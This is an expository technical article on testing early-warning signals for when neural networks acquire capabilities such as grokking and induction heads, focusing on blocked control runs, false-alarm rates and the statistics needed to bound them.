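The interference is a second training objective. It sorts the training examples into groups, then pushes the network to represent examples from the same group alike and examples from different groups differently. The form of the objective, its range of strengths and the spread of group sizes stay the same, while the grouping varies:

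- When examples with the same answer, (*a* + *b*) mod 97, shared a group, 22 of 30 runs generalised within 50,000 epochs.
- When examples with the same difference, (*a* − *b*) mod 97, shared a group, 14 of 15 did.
- When the groups were random, 0 of 20 did.

Howe made the random groups by shuffling the answers among the training examples once, at the start. Members of a group then had nothing in common, so the network could meet the objective only by memorising which examples belonged to which group. The first two groupings show that neither an extra objective nor a wrong one is enough to stop generalisation. Howe attributes this to sums and differences both requiring the same periodic features (wave-like functions of each number), which the network needs anyway to add.

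Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, tested this explanation with a grouping that is systematic but requires different features. Two examples shared a group if their first numbers fell in the same band of ten and their second numbers did too, so 23 + 41 was grouped with 28 + 45. Only 1 of 15 runs generalised. The explanation had predicted that these groups would behave like random ones, and they nearly did.

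The second control tested whether the *weight norm*, a measure of the overall size of the network's weights, could alone explain the results. Grouping by the true answer raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, and other work had shown that larger weights delay grokking. For each of 15 runs with the true grouping, Howe recorded the norm at every epoch, then trained an ordinary network from the same starting weights on the same examples, rescaling its weights at each step to match the record. All 15 of these networks memorised their training examples but did not generalise, and their outputs became extreme, with more than 99% of the probability on a single answer.

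As tests of a warning, both controls are more like the data-ablated language runs than the trap. One precursor of grokking is clustering, in which unseen sums with the same answer come to have similar representations. Almost no clustering appeared until late in training with random groups, and none appeared with matched norms, so a warning based on clustering would have little to detect. Other signals could still give false alarms on these runs. In the forecasting study, one of Howe's probes failed because it detected the intervention and not the approach of generalisation.

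### "Never" and "not yet"

The 50,000-epoch limit, about two and a half times the median for an ordinary network, stops late runs as well as blocked ones. Of the 95 runs in the main experiment on groupings, 44 had not generalised by the limit, and 35 of those were the random-group and matched-norm controls. The other nine had groupings that usually allow generalisation, eight grouped by answer and one by difference. Howe describes the stalled runs with the true grouping as "not dead", because their accuracy on unseen sums was still climbing slowly and had reached 28% in one example.

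Suppose a warning sounded on all nine of those runs and on none of the 35 controls. Counting all 44 runs as negatives would give a false-alarm rate of 20%, even though every alarm might have proved correct a little later.

Even with no interference, only three of the five networks Howe trained on subtraction generalised within the training budget. Several of the runs grouped by bands of ten had substantial accuracy on unseen sums when they stopped, and Howe concludes that the bands delayed generalisation far beyond the budget but did not prevent it.

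The matched-norm runs may also be late rather than blocked, but the delay would be far longer. In a separate experiment, Howe held the weight norm of ordinary networks at a series of fixed values. Above the best value, about 45, each additional 10 units multiplied the time to generalise by at least 31. Twenty units above it, the factor would be at least 31², or 961, and no network held that high generalised within the limit. The norms in the matched runs rose above 100. If the same rule held all the way from 45 to 105, the factor would be at least 31⁶, nearly 900 million. Such a long extrapolation is not reliable in detail, especially as the norm in the matched runs kept changing. But it suggests that a run could generalise in theory yet need more training than anyone could pay for, in which case an alarm on it would be false for all practical purposes.

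The random groups are harder to judge. At the strongest setting, accuracy on unseen sums stayed at chance, without the slow climb seen in the stalled runs. A flat line that long would be good evidence of a block for most capabilities, but it is weaker evidence in grokking, because ordinary networks also stay at chance for thousands of epochs before they suddenly improve. Twenty failures show that random groups greatly reduce the chance of generalising within 50,000 epochs, but not whether the networks would generalise by epoch 500,000.

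For the induction-head negatives, Howe can explain why a one-layer network won't form the usual circuit and why training without useful repetition doesn't favor forming it. Both arguments hold for a run of any length. A time limit can support such an argument but can't replace it.

The main false-alarm claim in Howe's forecasting study rests on 33 manufactured negatives. These are all language-model runs, so the random-group and matched-norm grokking controls don't count towards it. The study also uses a separate collection of 466 grokking runs. The total doesn't show which of the earlier controls are included, but some blocked runs must be, because Howe reports that trap negatives in this collection gave stronger signals than runs that went on to generalise.

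### Networks without weight decay

Xu makes negatives by a simpler method, training without *weight decay*. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and it often helps networks to grok. Xu trained three networks with strong weight decay and three with none on SCAN, and did the same on Dyck, a task in which the network has to track how deeply brackets are nested. All six networks with weight decay generalised, and none of the six without it did.

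The main warning signal is the *commutator defect*, which measures how much the order of training steps matters. Take two batches of training examples, *A* and *B*. Starting from the same weights, update the network on *A* and then *B*, and separately on *B* and then *A*. If the loss changes evenly around those weights, the two routes end in the same place. If it curves, they end apart. The defect is

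*D* = ‖*θ*_AB − *θ*_BA‖ / (‖*ηg*_A‖ × ‖*ηg*_B‖)

where *θ*_AB and *θ*_BA are the weights at the end of each route, *g*_A and *g*_B are the gradients on the two batches, and *η* is the step size. The signal crosses its threshold when *D* exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training.

Xu reports no false positives, but bases this on none of the 6 controls having generalised. Xu does not report in how many of them the defect crossed its threshold. The comparison therefore shows that the controls were negative runs, but not whether the warning gave false alarms on them.

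Results in Xu (2026), *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, give some reason to expect alarms. Xu trained networks on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, and four grokked under the standard settings. The other two, *a*² + *ab* + *b*² and *a*³ + *ab*, never did, yet the defect still grew 30- to 50-fold, which would satisfy the tenfold part of the threshold. Xu concludes that a rising defect is necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

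Nothing in the set-up of these two operations is known to block generalisation, although they look like natural trap negatives because the precursor is present and the event is missing. The standard runs lasted at most 200,000 steps, and accuracy on the two operations reached up to 78% in some conditions. With a lower learning rate, weaker weight decay and an extra layer, Xu also found grokking at about 570,000 steps instead of about 3,000. Under a 200,000-step limit, those successful runs would have been counted as negatives.

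Removing weight decay doesn't reliably block grokking either. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), 20% of networks with about 12,000 weights still grokked addition modulo 10 without weight decay. The share rose to 90% at a weight decay of 0.1 and fell to zero at 1.0, the value Xu uses to induce grokking. A weight decay that prevents grokking in one network can evidently allow it in another.

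*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) follows a different kind of network, trained without weight decay. It had not grokked at about 100,000 steps but had by a million. In a related experiment in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network without weight decay also grokked, then lost its ability to generalise. A researcher who checked such a network only early or only at the very end could record a negative run in either case. Xu's weight records for Dyck at the learning rate used in the comparison cover only about 20,000 steps. The networks and tasks differ too much to convert step counts directly, but the Dyck controls could well be budget-censored.

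Weight decay changes the measurements as well as the outcome. Xu also tracks the mismatch between two weight matrices in the attention layers. This mismatch shrinks almost to nothing in the Dyck networks that grok and stays high in the controls. Xu attributes the shrinkage to weight decay, which acts only on the networks that grok. The two groups might therefore differ on this signal even if neither had learned to generalise. A better control would keep the weight decay and block generalisation by some other means.

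Xu also uses a *random-walk null*, similar to the surrogate series in climate research. It replaces the path of the weights during training with an artificial path whose steps have the same lengths but random directions. The test compares their concentration, the share of the movement that lies along a single direction. Concentration in the grokking runs was more than three standard deviations above that of the random walks, which rules out aimless drift as the explanation. But a random walk is a poor substitute for a network that trains normally and fails to generalise. In the arithmetic experiments, the networks without weight decay also had moderately high concentration, so concentration above the random-walk level doesn't distinguish runs that will grok from runs that won't.

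Two more negatives were accidental. When Xu tried a wider range of learning rates, 12 of 13 SCAN runs and 15 of 16 Dyck runs grokked. The one run on each task that didn't grok had the usual weight decay and nothing deliberately preventing grokking, so it may just have needed more training. Someone monitoring real training would most often face this kind of run. Xu's run-by-run tables list only the runs that grokked, so they don't show whether the alarm sounded on the other two.

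## What did the warning rules do on the blocked runs?

Unlike Xu, Howe counted the alarms on blocked runs. For the language models, a rule based on the previous-token head alone raised no alarm on the 23 blocked runs in bigram languages, but it raised one on each of the ten in the trap language. A stricter rule raised no alarms on any of the 33 runs. Howe also found that no rule had an acceptable false-alarm rate on one set of negatives in a separate collection of grokking runs.

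### The main experiment

Howe trained 45 small transformers on a bigram language. Thirty could learn induction, ten were data-ablated, and five had only one layer. Howe varied the distance between repeated stretches of text because, in the first version of the language, a network could predict them from position alone.

The alarm threshold was a previous-token score of 0.10. The event was a copy advantage of 2 nats, at which the network typically gives the correct token about 7.4 times as much probability when it can copy from earlier text.

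None of the 15 blocked runs set off an alarm. All 30 unblocked runs learned induction, and in every one the alarm came before the learning did, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of training (range 825 to 1,125 steps).

Previous-token scores in the data-ablated runs peaked between 0.036 and 0.061, so even the highest reached only about 60% of the 0.10 threshold. Howe reports that the induction score never exceeded 0.014 in the one-layer runs, but does not report how close their previous-token score came to the threshold.

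Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the data-ablated runs and cause false alarms. The head did not form, because it has little use in a bigram language without repetition.

Some independent evidence suggests that the two heads also fail together on real text. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained two-layer networks on part of the Pile, a large collection of text, and identified the tokens most closely tied to repeated sequences. When training ignored the network's errors on those tokens, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and previous-token heads showed a similar pattern. This is a little surprising, since knowing the previous token should help to predict English for other reasons too. But they trained only four networks in each condition and did not test an alarm threshold, so a weakened head might still have set off Howe's rule.

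### What the alarm added

Anyone who knew the training settings and had seen a few earlier runs could have predicted roughly when induction would appear. All 30 events fell within a window of 1,750 steps, and the latest came at only 1.31 times the step count of the earliest. Howe had required a ratio of at least 1.3 for the experiment to count as a test of forecasting individual runs, so it barely qualified.

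The alarm narrowed the window to a median of 300 steps, about a sixth of its original width. Howe used 15 of the runs to measure how far the event fell from 975 steps after the alarm, then set an interval intended to contain the event 90% of the time. The intervals contained the event in all 15 of the other runs. The test was not blind, because Howe did not keep the calibration runs blind.

Howe also tried a simpler rule, which raises an alarm when the training loss falls below a threshold. Howe picked the threshold with hindsight to give the rule its best chance. Across the 30 runs, the order of its alarms matched the order of the events as well as the precursor's did, with a rank correlation of 0.977 for both (1 would mean exactly the same order). But its median lead was 50 steps, and in the worst case the alarm came 25 steps after the event, so the loss rule was mostly detecting induction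 as it happened.

Howe pre-registered rank correlation as the only measure for this comparison, and the two rules tied on it. Howe concedes that this choice was a mistake and now also reports lead time.

There is no false-alarm count for the loss rule on the blocked runs. The rule would probably have done well on the data-ablated runs, because without repeated text to copy, the loss can't fall much below the level achievable with bigram probabilities. A rule that fires only once the event is under way can easily avoid false alarms, so a low false-alarm rate is impressive only if the rule also fires early enough to be useful.

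A long lead over grokking doesn't show that a signal is related to it either, because almost anything that happens early in training will have a lead. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 180 small transformers on nine algebraic tasks and recorded when their hidden units began to share a common pattern. The paper withdraws an earlier version's claims that this synchronisation was a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of the underlying circuit. Memorisation of the training examples came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and its average lead was longer than that of synchronisation.

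A better test is whether runs with an early signal also have an early event. The correlation between the two times was only 0.18 in Sivasankar's experiments, compared with 0.977 for Howe's precursor. But only one of the 180 runs failed to grok, which is too few to estimate a useful false-alarm rate.

Public models have the same limitation. Howe applied the precursor rule to seven public model suites, five from Pythia and two from OLMo, and the precursor came before the capability in all of them. In four of the five Pythia suites, it also came before an alarm from the best loss threshold. In OLMo-2, the precursor was present at the 1-billion-token checkpoint, and the capability first appeared at the 21-billion-token checkpoint. But every suite eventually learned induction, so none of these alarms could have been false. The Pythia suites also share a batch size and context length and all learned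 induction after about 2.1 billion tokens, so they can't show whether the alarm distinguishes runs that learn induction early from runs that learn it late.

### Blind tests on new configurations

Howe next fixed the whole rule, including a forecast that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, before testing it on new kinds of run. The first test used a wider network and text with less repetition. The rule raised an alarm in all ten unblocked runs, and induction appeared within the forecast interval in all ten. Howe had required seven. The median lead was 1,012 steps. The rule raised no alarms in the three blocked runs.

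For the second test, Howe returned to the original network but generated a new bigram language. Again all ten alarms came before the event, with a median lead of 987.5 steps, and nine of the ten events fell inside the interval. The rule again raised no alarm on the three blocked runs. Howe had expected the fixed interval to be the weakest part of the rule, but these results were better than predicted.

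The fixed interval failed when training ran at a different pace. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and event. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm typically came at 84% of the time to the event, which puts the event at about 1.19 times the alarm step. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, the forecast was 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and all five events fell in that range. But for an alarm at step 5,000, that range runs from step 5,550 to 6,800, which is about four times as wide as the fixed interval.

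The three blind tests contain 25 unblocked runs but only about eight blocked ones, so they provide much more evidence about timing than about false alarms. None had five negatives, so they also fall short of Howe's own standard, which requires at least five in each part of the data when choosing and testing a rule. Howe adopted that standard after an attempt with only one negative failed. With a single negative, the measured false-alarm rate can only be 0% or 100%, and any threshold even slightly above that run's highest score makes it 0%.

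### The trap language

The precursor rule failed in the trap language, where the previous-token head is useful even without induction, as Howe had predicted. All ten blocked runs crossed the 0.10 threshold, between steps 650 and 4,400. With the fixed interval, the earliest alarm would have forecast induction by step 1,775 in a network that could not learn it.

Howe's remedy was a *conjunction rule*, which raises an alarm only when the previous-token head and an early trace of copying behaviour appear at the same evaluation. Howe had specified this rule before the test as well. It raised no alarm on the ten blocked runs. On the ten unblocked runs, its alarms came in the same order as the events and preceded them by a median of 1,900 steps (range 1,525 to 2,100).

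The lead is about twice as long as in the main experiment, but that doesn't make the conjunction an earlier signal. Leads tend to grow in proportion to the time a network takes to learn induction, and the extra pattern in the trap language probably slowed that learning.

Another rule, based on the first rise in the induction score, also gave no false alarms in the trap language. Its alarms matched the order of events almost as well, with a correlation of 0.988, but the median lead was only 550 steps. Some users might accept the shorter warning because this rule is simpler than the conjunction and measures the capability's own circuit.

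The behavioural signal's performance by itself is less clear. Howe writes that it "false-alarms transiently" on 2 of 10 "positives", meaning runs in which induction appears, but by Howe's own definition, only a negative run can have a false alarm. If "positives" is a slip for "negatives", the signal had a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the word is correct, the signal appeared too early in two successful runs, and Howe doesn't report how often it appeared in the blocked ones. The first reading seems more likely, because Howe concludes that neither signal is good enough alone. The conjunction rule's count of zero is the same either way.

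The difference affects how well the conjunction protects against false alarms. A previous-token head that improves the network's predictions will probably remain once it has formed. The first condition is then always met, and whether a false alarm occurs depends only on the behavioural signal. If that signal did appear briefly in two blocked runs, the previous-token score must have been below the threshold at the time, most likely early in training. The same brief signal a few thousand steps later would have triggered the conjunction rule.

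The accuracy of the conjunction's timing is also hard to explain. In the main experiment, the gradual rise in copying before the event was essentially uncorrelated with when the event came (a correlation of −0.03), and Howe concluded that the timing information is in the circuit rather than in early behaviour. Yet in the trap language the head forms early for other reasons, so the behavioural signal presumably determines when the conjunction rule goes off. Howe doesn't resolve this, and ten runs in one language are too few to tell whether the perfect ordering would happen again.

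### Adding up the 33 blocked runs

Howe's main claim about false alarms is that there were none in 33 manufactured negatives. The paper gives the number of blocked runs for every experiment except the third blind test. The others add up to 31, so the third test must have had two. The total number of language-model runs agrees with this. The other experiments account for 111 of the 118 runs, including 20 that varied the learning rate and batch size. That leaves seven for the third blind test, five of them unblocked.

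| Experiment | Unblocked runs | Blocked runs | False alarms, precursor alone | False alarms, conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind test: wider network, less repetition | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind test: new bigram language | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trap language | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Blind test: new learning rate | 5 | 2 (inferred) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | 33 | 10 | 0 |

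Only the conjunction rule gave no false alarms. The precursor alone gave false alarms on 10 of the 33 runs, or 30%. That rate depends mainly on how many trap runs Howe chose to include. With 100 trap runs instead of ten, it would probably have been over 80%.

Howe reports zero alarms for the conjunction on the ten data-ablated runs in the main experiment and on the ten trap runs. We can infer zero alarms on the remaining runs, because the conjunction can't raise an alarm unless the previous-token score crosses its threshold. The score never crossed it in the 23 bigram runs, so those runs tested the behavioural half of the rule very little. Nearly all the evidence that adding the behavioural condition prevents false alarms comes from the ten trap runs.

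The conjunction raised no alarms in 33 runs, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate well above zero. The conjunction is also not the rule that passed the three blind tests of timing, in which Howe measured the forecast interval from the precursor's alarm. Howe recommends that laboratories use the conjunction with a proportional interval, but the evidence for that combination is a retrospective fit that includes the ten unblocked trap runs, and the combination has not had its own blind test.

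### Grokking runs where no rule was good enough

Before the language-model experiments, Howe had tried to forecast grokking in a collection of 466 earlier runs. Some runs trained transformers on modular arithmetic, and others trained simpler networks to recognise handwritten digits. A rule was acceptable if it raised an alarm on no more than 5% of the negative runs, which allows no false alarms when there are fewer than 20 negatives.

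No rule met the limit in an arithmetic collection that contained trap negatives, runs in which the structure needed for generalisation had formed but the network still didn't generalise. These blocked runs showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before grokking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a progress score reaches 0.6 in the blocked runs but only 0.4 in successful runs before the event. A threshold of 0.3 catches the successful runs in time but also gives false alarms on the blocked ones. A threshold of 0.7 avoids the false alarms, but successful runs cross it too late to give any warning. No threshold avoids both problems, so the forecaster needs a different signal.

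Howe doesn't identify these trap negatives individually. If they include stalled runs like those in Howe's experiment on groupings, the failure to meet the 5% limit may be partly due to how Howe labelled the runs. One stalled run scored 0.54 on a measure of the wave-like number features that modular addition requires, and that score was still rising when training stopped. No run in that experiment passed 0.8 without generalising.

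Forecasting worked better on the handwritten digits. A rule that combined several signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps on runs it had not been fitted to, about 60% of the delay before generalisation. It raised no false alarms on structurally blocked runs. On a new set of runs, for which Howe had registered predictions in advance, the lead was 18,000 steps. The rule stopped giving useful warnings when Howe changed the training recipe.

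The longest lead in the grokking study, 34,200 steps, came from a probe that needed only measurements from inside the network, not correct answers. The probe passed its first validation but raised false alarms when Howe tested it on new structurally blocked runs. A closer look at individual runs showed that it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training procedure, which were present whether or not the network was going to generalise.

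## How low a false-alarm rate do a few dozen negatives prove?

Thirty-three blocked runs without a false alarm show, with 95% confidence, that a rule's false-alarm rate is below about 8.7%, but not that it is below 5%, the limit Howe set for an acceptable rule. A rule with a 5% false-alarm rate would still have an 18% chance of producing none in 33 blocked runs.

### The limit for zero alarms

Let *p* be a rule's true false-alarm rate, the share of runs on which it would raise an alarm if we could test it on an endless supply of similar negatives. The chance that it stays silent on one run is 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that it stays silent on all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

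(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

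| Negative runs, all without an alarm | 95% upper limit | Rule of three | Where the number comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | Each of Howe's first two blind tests |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | Howe's minimum for choosing or testing a rule |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | Howe's blocked trap runs |
| 33 | 8.7% | 9.1% | All of Howe's blocked language-model runs |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | Fewest runs that can prove a rate below 5% |
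| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | Fewest runs that can prove a rate below 1% |

Five negative runs prove very little about a rule's false-alarm rate. One alarm in five runs is a rate of 20%, so a rule meets a 5% cap only if it raises no alarms at all. A rule with a true false-alarm rate of 13% has about an even chance of doing that.

The 95% describes how often the method works. If many researchers each tested a rule on a fixed number of negatives and calculated the limit this way, at most 5% of them would get a limit below their rule's true rate. The 95% isn't the probability that Howe's rule has a rate below 8.7%, which would also depend on how good we thought the rule was beforehand.

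A researcher can accept lower confidence. Howe's 33 runs support a rate below 5%, but with only 82% confidence. For 90% confidence, 45 clean runs would be enough. Carter and Woolson suggest that a lower standard may suit early trials, which decide only whether a treatment deserves more study. In their example, a cancer drug causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson also warn against inferring from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.

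Ruling out rarer errors takes much larger samples. For tools that screen documents for AI-written text, a false alarm means flagging a human author's work. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that proving a false-alarm rate below 0.1% takes at least 2,995 human documents with no false alert. The same calculation applies to safety tests that try to make a model produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) finds that if a model's true rate of harmful output is 1%, it takes 299 trials to keep the chance of wrongly passing it below 5%.

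Kaur also objects to dismissing clean results as worthless, and proposes measuring how far they should shift our beliefs. Howe's record of zero alarms in 33 runs is about six times as likely if the true rate is 5% as if it is 10%, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the lower one at about 86%. The runs are therefore useful evidence that the rule is fairly good, though they can't establish that it meets the 5% limit.

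A single false alarm would have raised the upper limit for the 33 blocked runs from 8.7% to 13.6%. For 100 cases at 90% confidence, *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives an upper limit of 2.3% after no failures, 3.8% after one, 9.1% after five and 15.0% after ten. Proving a rate below 5% at 95% confidence takes 59 negatives if there are no false alarms and 93 if there is one.

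The researcher has to choose the number of negatives before seeing the results. Suppose a researcher tests a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 20% on five negatives, and tries five new ones whenever the rule raises an alarm. The rule has a 33% chance of passing the first batch with no alarms, and a 70% chance of passing at least one of the first three. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* notes that a researcher who decides when to stop by looking at the results needs a different, sequential method.

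### What counts as one negative?

The formula assumes that every negative adds independent evidence, but not all measurements in an experiment do. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, simulated a decision-making system with 24 components and tested a method for finding faulty ones. With no faults present, the method gave no stable false signal on any of the 20 components they could assess, for an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component once for every level of demand at which they tested it gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, but the same component at two levels of demand is hardly two independent cases. Zhu and Chang use the 20 components for their main result and call the 5.4% limit descriptive. They don't treat any of the experiment's 3,456,000 simulated episodes as an independent unit.

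A thousand checkpoints without an alarm in one training run still count as only one negative run, because a network that has no previous-token head at one checkpoint probably won't have one at the next.

Howe's runs started from different random weights, so we can reasonably treat them as independent tests of the rule in the languages Howe used, but not of how it would do in other languages. All ten blocked trap runs used the same trap language, so we have a sample of one for estimating how often the rule would fail in a newly invented trap language, and the upper limit on that failure rate is 95%.

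Combining different kinds of negative can hide a weakness. The previous-token head alone had an average false-alarm rate of 30%, but it failed on every trap run. The conjunction rule raised no false alarms, but its combined limit could hide a similar weakness. If its true rate were 25% on trap runs and zero on all the others, the average over the 33 runs would be 7.6%, within the 8.7% limit, and there would still be a 6% chance of seeing no alarms in ten trap runs. Taken separately, the trap runs support a limit no lower than 26%, and the 23 bigram runs support one of 12%. To prove a rate below 5% separately for data-ablated, one-layer and trap runs, Howe would need 59 of each, or 177 in total.

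Separating the groups can even change which alarms count as false. Zhu and Chang also ran a detector that signals the need for recalibration when the system's behaviour changes. It sounded on 29 of 45 batches of fault-free data, an apparent false-alarm rate of 64%. The batches came from three levels of demand, with 15 at each. The detector gave no alarms at the middle level, where Zhu and Chang had set it up, but sounded on 15 of 15 and 14 of 15 batches at the other two. Behaviour really had changed at those levels, so the alarms were arguably correct.

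### Choosing a threshold and then testing it

A record with no false alarms is good evidence only if the forecaster fixed the rule before seeing the negatives. Suppose a forecaster measures the warning signal on five negative runs and sets the threshold just above the highest value. The rule will have no false alarms on those runs, even if the signal is pure noise. A sixth negative run has a one in six chance of exceeding the other five, so such a threshold has an average false-alarm rate of about 17%.

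More data doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) generated 1,000 artificial data sets, each with about 500 negatives and 500 positives. For each, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-positive rate at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%, because a threshold fitted exactly to the limit is about as likely to be slightly too low as slightly too high. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better.

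Their solution is to set a stricter threshold, using negatives that played no part in building the signal. The forecaster ranks these negatives by signal strength and takes one of the highest values as the threshold. Choosing the very highest gives a true false-alarm rate above 5% only if all *n* negatives happen to fall below the level that the top 5% of negatives exceed. The chance of that is 0.95^*n*. To keep it to 5% or less, the forecaster needs

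*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

or 59 negatives. With 93, the forecaster can use the second-highest value and catch more events.

The answer is again 59 because the calculation is the same as for a clean record. But here the absence of alarms among the 59 is not evidence, because the threshold guarantees it. The assurance comes from the ranking argument, which holds only if the forecaster chose the signal, and which rank to use, without looking at these negatives. It fails if the forecaster tries several signals and keeps the best. Among 20 unrelated rules, each with a true false-alarm rate of 20%, at least one is almost certain to raise no alarms on five negatives. Howe avoided this problem in the main results by specifying the thresholds and the conjunction before scoring the runs.

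Some data sets have fewer than the minimum of 59 cases. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) considers one with only 31 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, where the error to limit is telling a patient with the disease that they are healthy. The paper avoids the minimum by assuming that the measurements follow a particular statistical model, which it uses to estimate how often extreme values should occur.

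The same approach would give a much lower false-alarm estimate for Howe's data-ablated runs. Their previous-token scores peaked between 0.036 and 0.061, well below the alarm threshold of 0.10. The threshold is roughly six standard deviations above the average peak, so if such peaks follow a bell curve, a false alarm on another data-ablated run would be extremely unlikely. The 26% limit for ten clean runs doesn't take this margin into account, so it is probably too high here. But ten runs are too few to show whether the bell curve holds that far out, and the margin doesn't apply to trap runs, where the score did cross the threshold.

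### Conformal p-values

A forecaster can also compare each new run directly with the negatives. The *conformal p-value* is roughly the share of runs, counting the new one, with a signal at least as strong as the new run's. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the formula for scores where low values are suspicious. For a warning signal, where high values are suspicious, it becomes

*p* = (1 + number of negatives with a signal at least as strong) / (*n* + 1)

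If the forecaster raises an alarm whenever *p* is 0.05 or less, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% on average. This holds for any signal, as long as the forecaster chose it without using these negatives and the new run is *exchangeable* with them, meaning that swapping it with any of them would not change the signal's statistics.

With *n* negatives, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so the rule can never raise an alarm with fewer than 19. With 33, it raises one only if the new run's signal is stronger than that of every negative, which gives a p-value of 1/34, or 2.9%. Howe's ten trap runs would be too few on their own, because the p-value could never fall below 9%.

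The method needs only 19 negatives instead of 59 because its guarantee is weaker. The 5% is an average over many possible sets of negatives, and the forecaster has only one. With 19 negatives, there is a 38% chance that the rule's true false-alarm rate is above 5%. With 59, that chance is still about 43%, because the rule then raises an alarm even when two of the negatives have signals at least as strong as the new run's. To bring that chance below 5%, the forecaster would have to raise an alarm only when the new run's signal is stronger than all 59.

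Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show that the p-values of different new runs depend on one another because the forecaster compares them all with the same negatives. If those negatives happened to have unusually weak signals, every later run would be more likely to cause a false alarm. They also derive a limit on the false-alarm rate that holds for every threshold at once. This limit is looser, but it lets a forecaster choose the threshold after seeing the negatives.

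### Many monitors and repeated checks

A laboratory would probably want warnings for several capabilities. If it runs 20 independent monitors on one training run and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Related monitors would tend to sound on the same runs, which would usually lower the figure. If all 20 always sounded together, it would be 5%.

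To keep the overall rate below 5% however the monitors are related, the laboratory could hold each one to 0.25%, but proving a rate that low takes 1,197 clean negatives. If it instead treated the 20 monitors as a single rule that sounds an alarm whenever any of them does, 59 negatives without an alarm would be enough, provided they tested each monitor fairly. A run in which the laboratory has blocked one capability may still develop the other 19, so alarms for those could be correct.

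Checking the same monitor repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm, as with the beehives. If a climate scientist tested for rising autocorrelation every year for ten years, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test and independent data each time, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40% even if nothing was changing.

Howe's 8.7% limit is a rate per run, so it already accounts for repeated checks, but it applies only to runs of similar length with similar spacing between checks.

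A rate per check and a rate over time differ most when checks are frequent. For *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of people driving cars that can partly steer and brake themselves. One task is to predict when the driver will switch the automation on, using readings taken every half-second. At 7,200 readings an hour, a 5% false-positive rate per reading would produce about 360 false positives per hour of manual driving. Drivers switched the automation on only about 11 times per recorded hour. Wang and colleagues therefore also report false alarms per hour and how far ahead the warnings come.

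### How many of the alarms are true?

Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false if the event is rare. Suppose a laboratory monitors 100 training runs, a dangerous capability appears in five of them, and the rule catches all five. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the other 95 runs produce an average of 4.75 false alarms, so about half of the alarms (4.75 out of 9.75) are false.

In general,

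share of alarms that are true = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the *base rate* (the share of runs in which the event occurs), *d* is the share of events that the rule catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table shows the share of alarms that would be false for a rule that never misses an event.

| Events per 100 runs | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 8.7% |
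|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 16% | 49% | 62% |
| 50 | 1% | 5% | 8% |

Howe's 33 clean runs can't rule out the right-hand column. We also can't use them to determine which row applies, because Howe chose how many runs to block. Nearly every ordinary language model learns induction, so even a mediocre rule for that capability would give few false alarms in practice. Anyone monitoring for a capability that appears in one run in 100 would need a much better rule.

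Missed events make the share of false alarms higher still. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, rising variance detected 25% of approaching tipping points in the simulated population at a 5% false-alarm rate. If five systems in 100 were approaching a tipping point, 79% of alarms would be false. For the water fleas, variance detected only 5% at the same false-alarm rate, so 95% of alarms would be false. Since 95% of all the systems have no tipping point ahead, an alarm would not change the forecaster's estimate of the risk.

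Wang and colleagues found something similar when they tried to predict when drivers would take back control from the automation. Models did better when the data included the driver's own inputs, such as steering, as the takeover began. Without those inputs, and with the data ending before the takeover, every model scored close to the base rate, so its alarms were right little more often than randomly timed ones.

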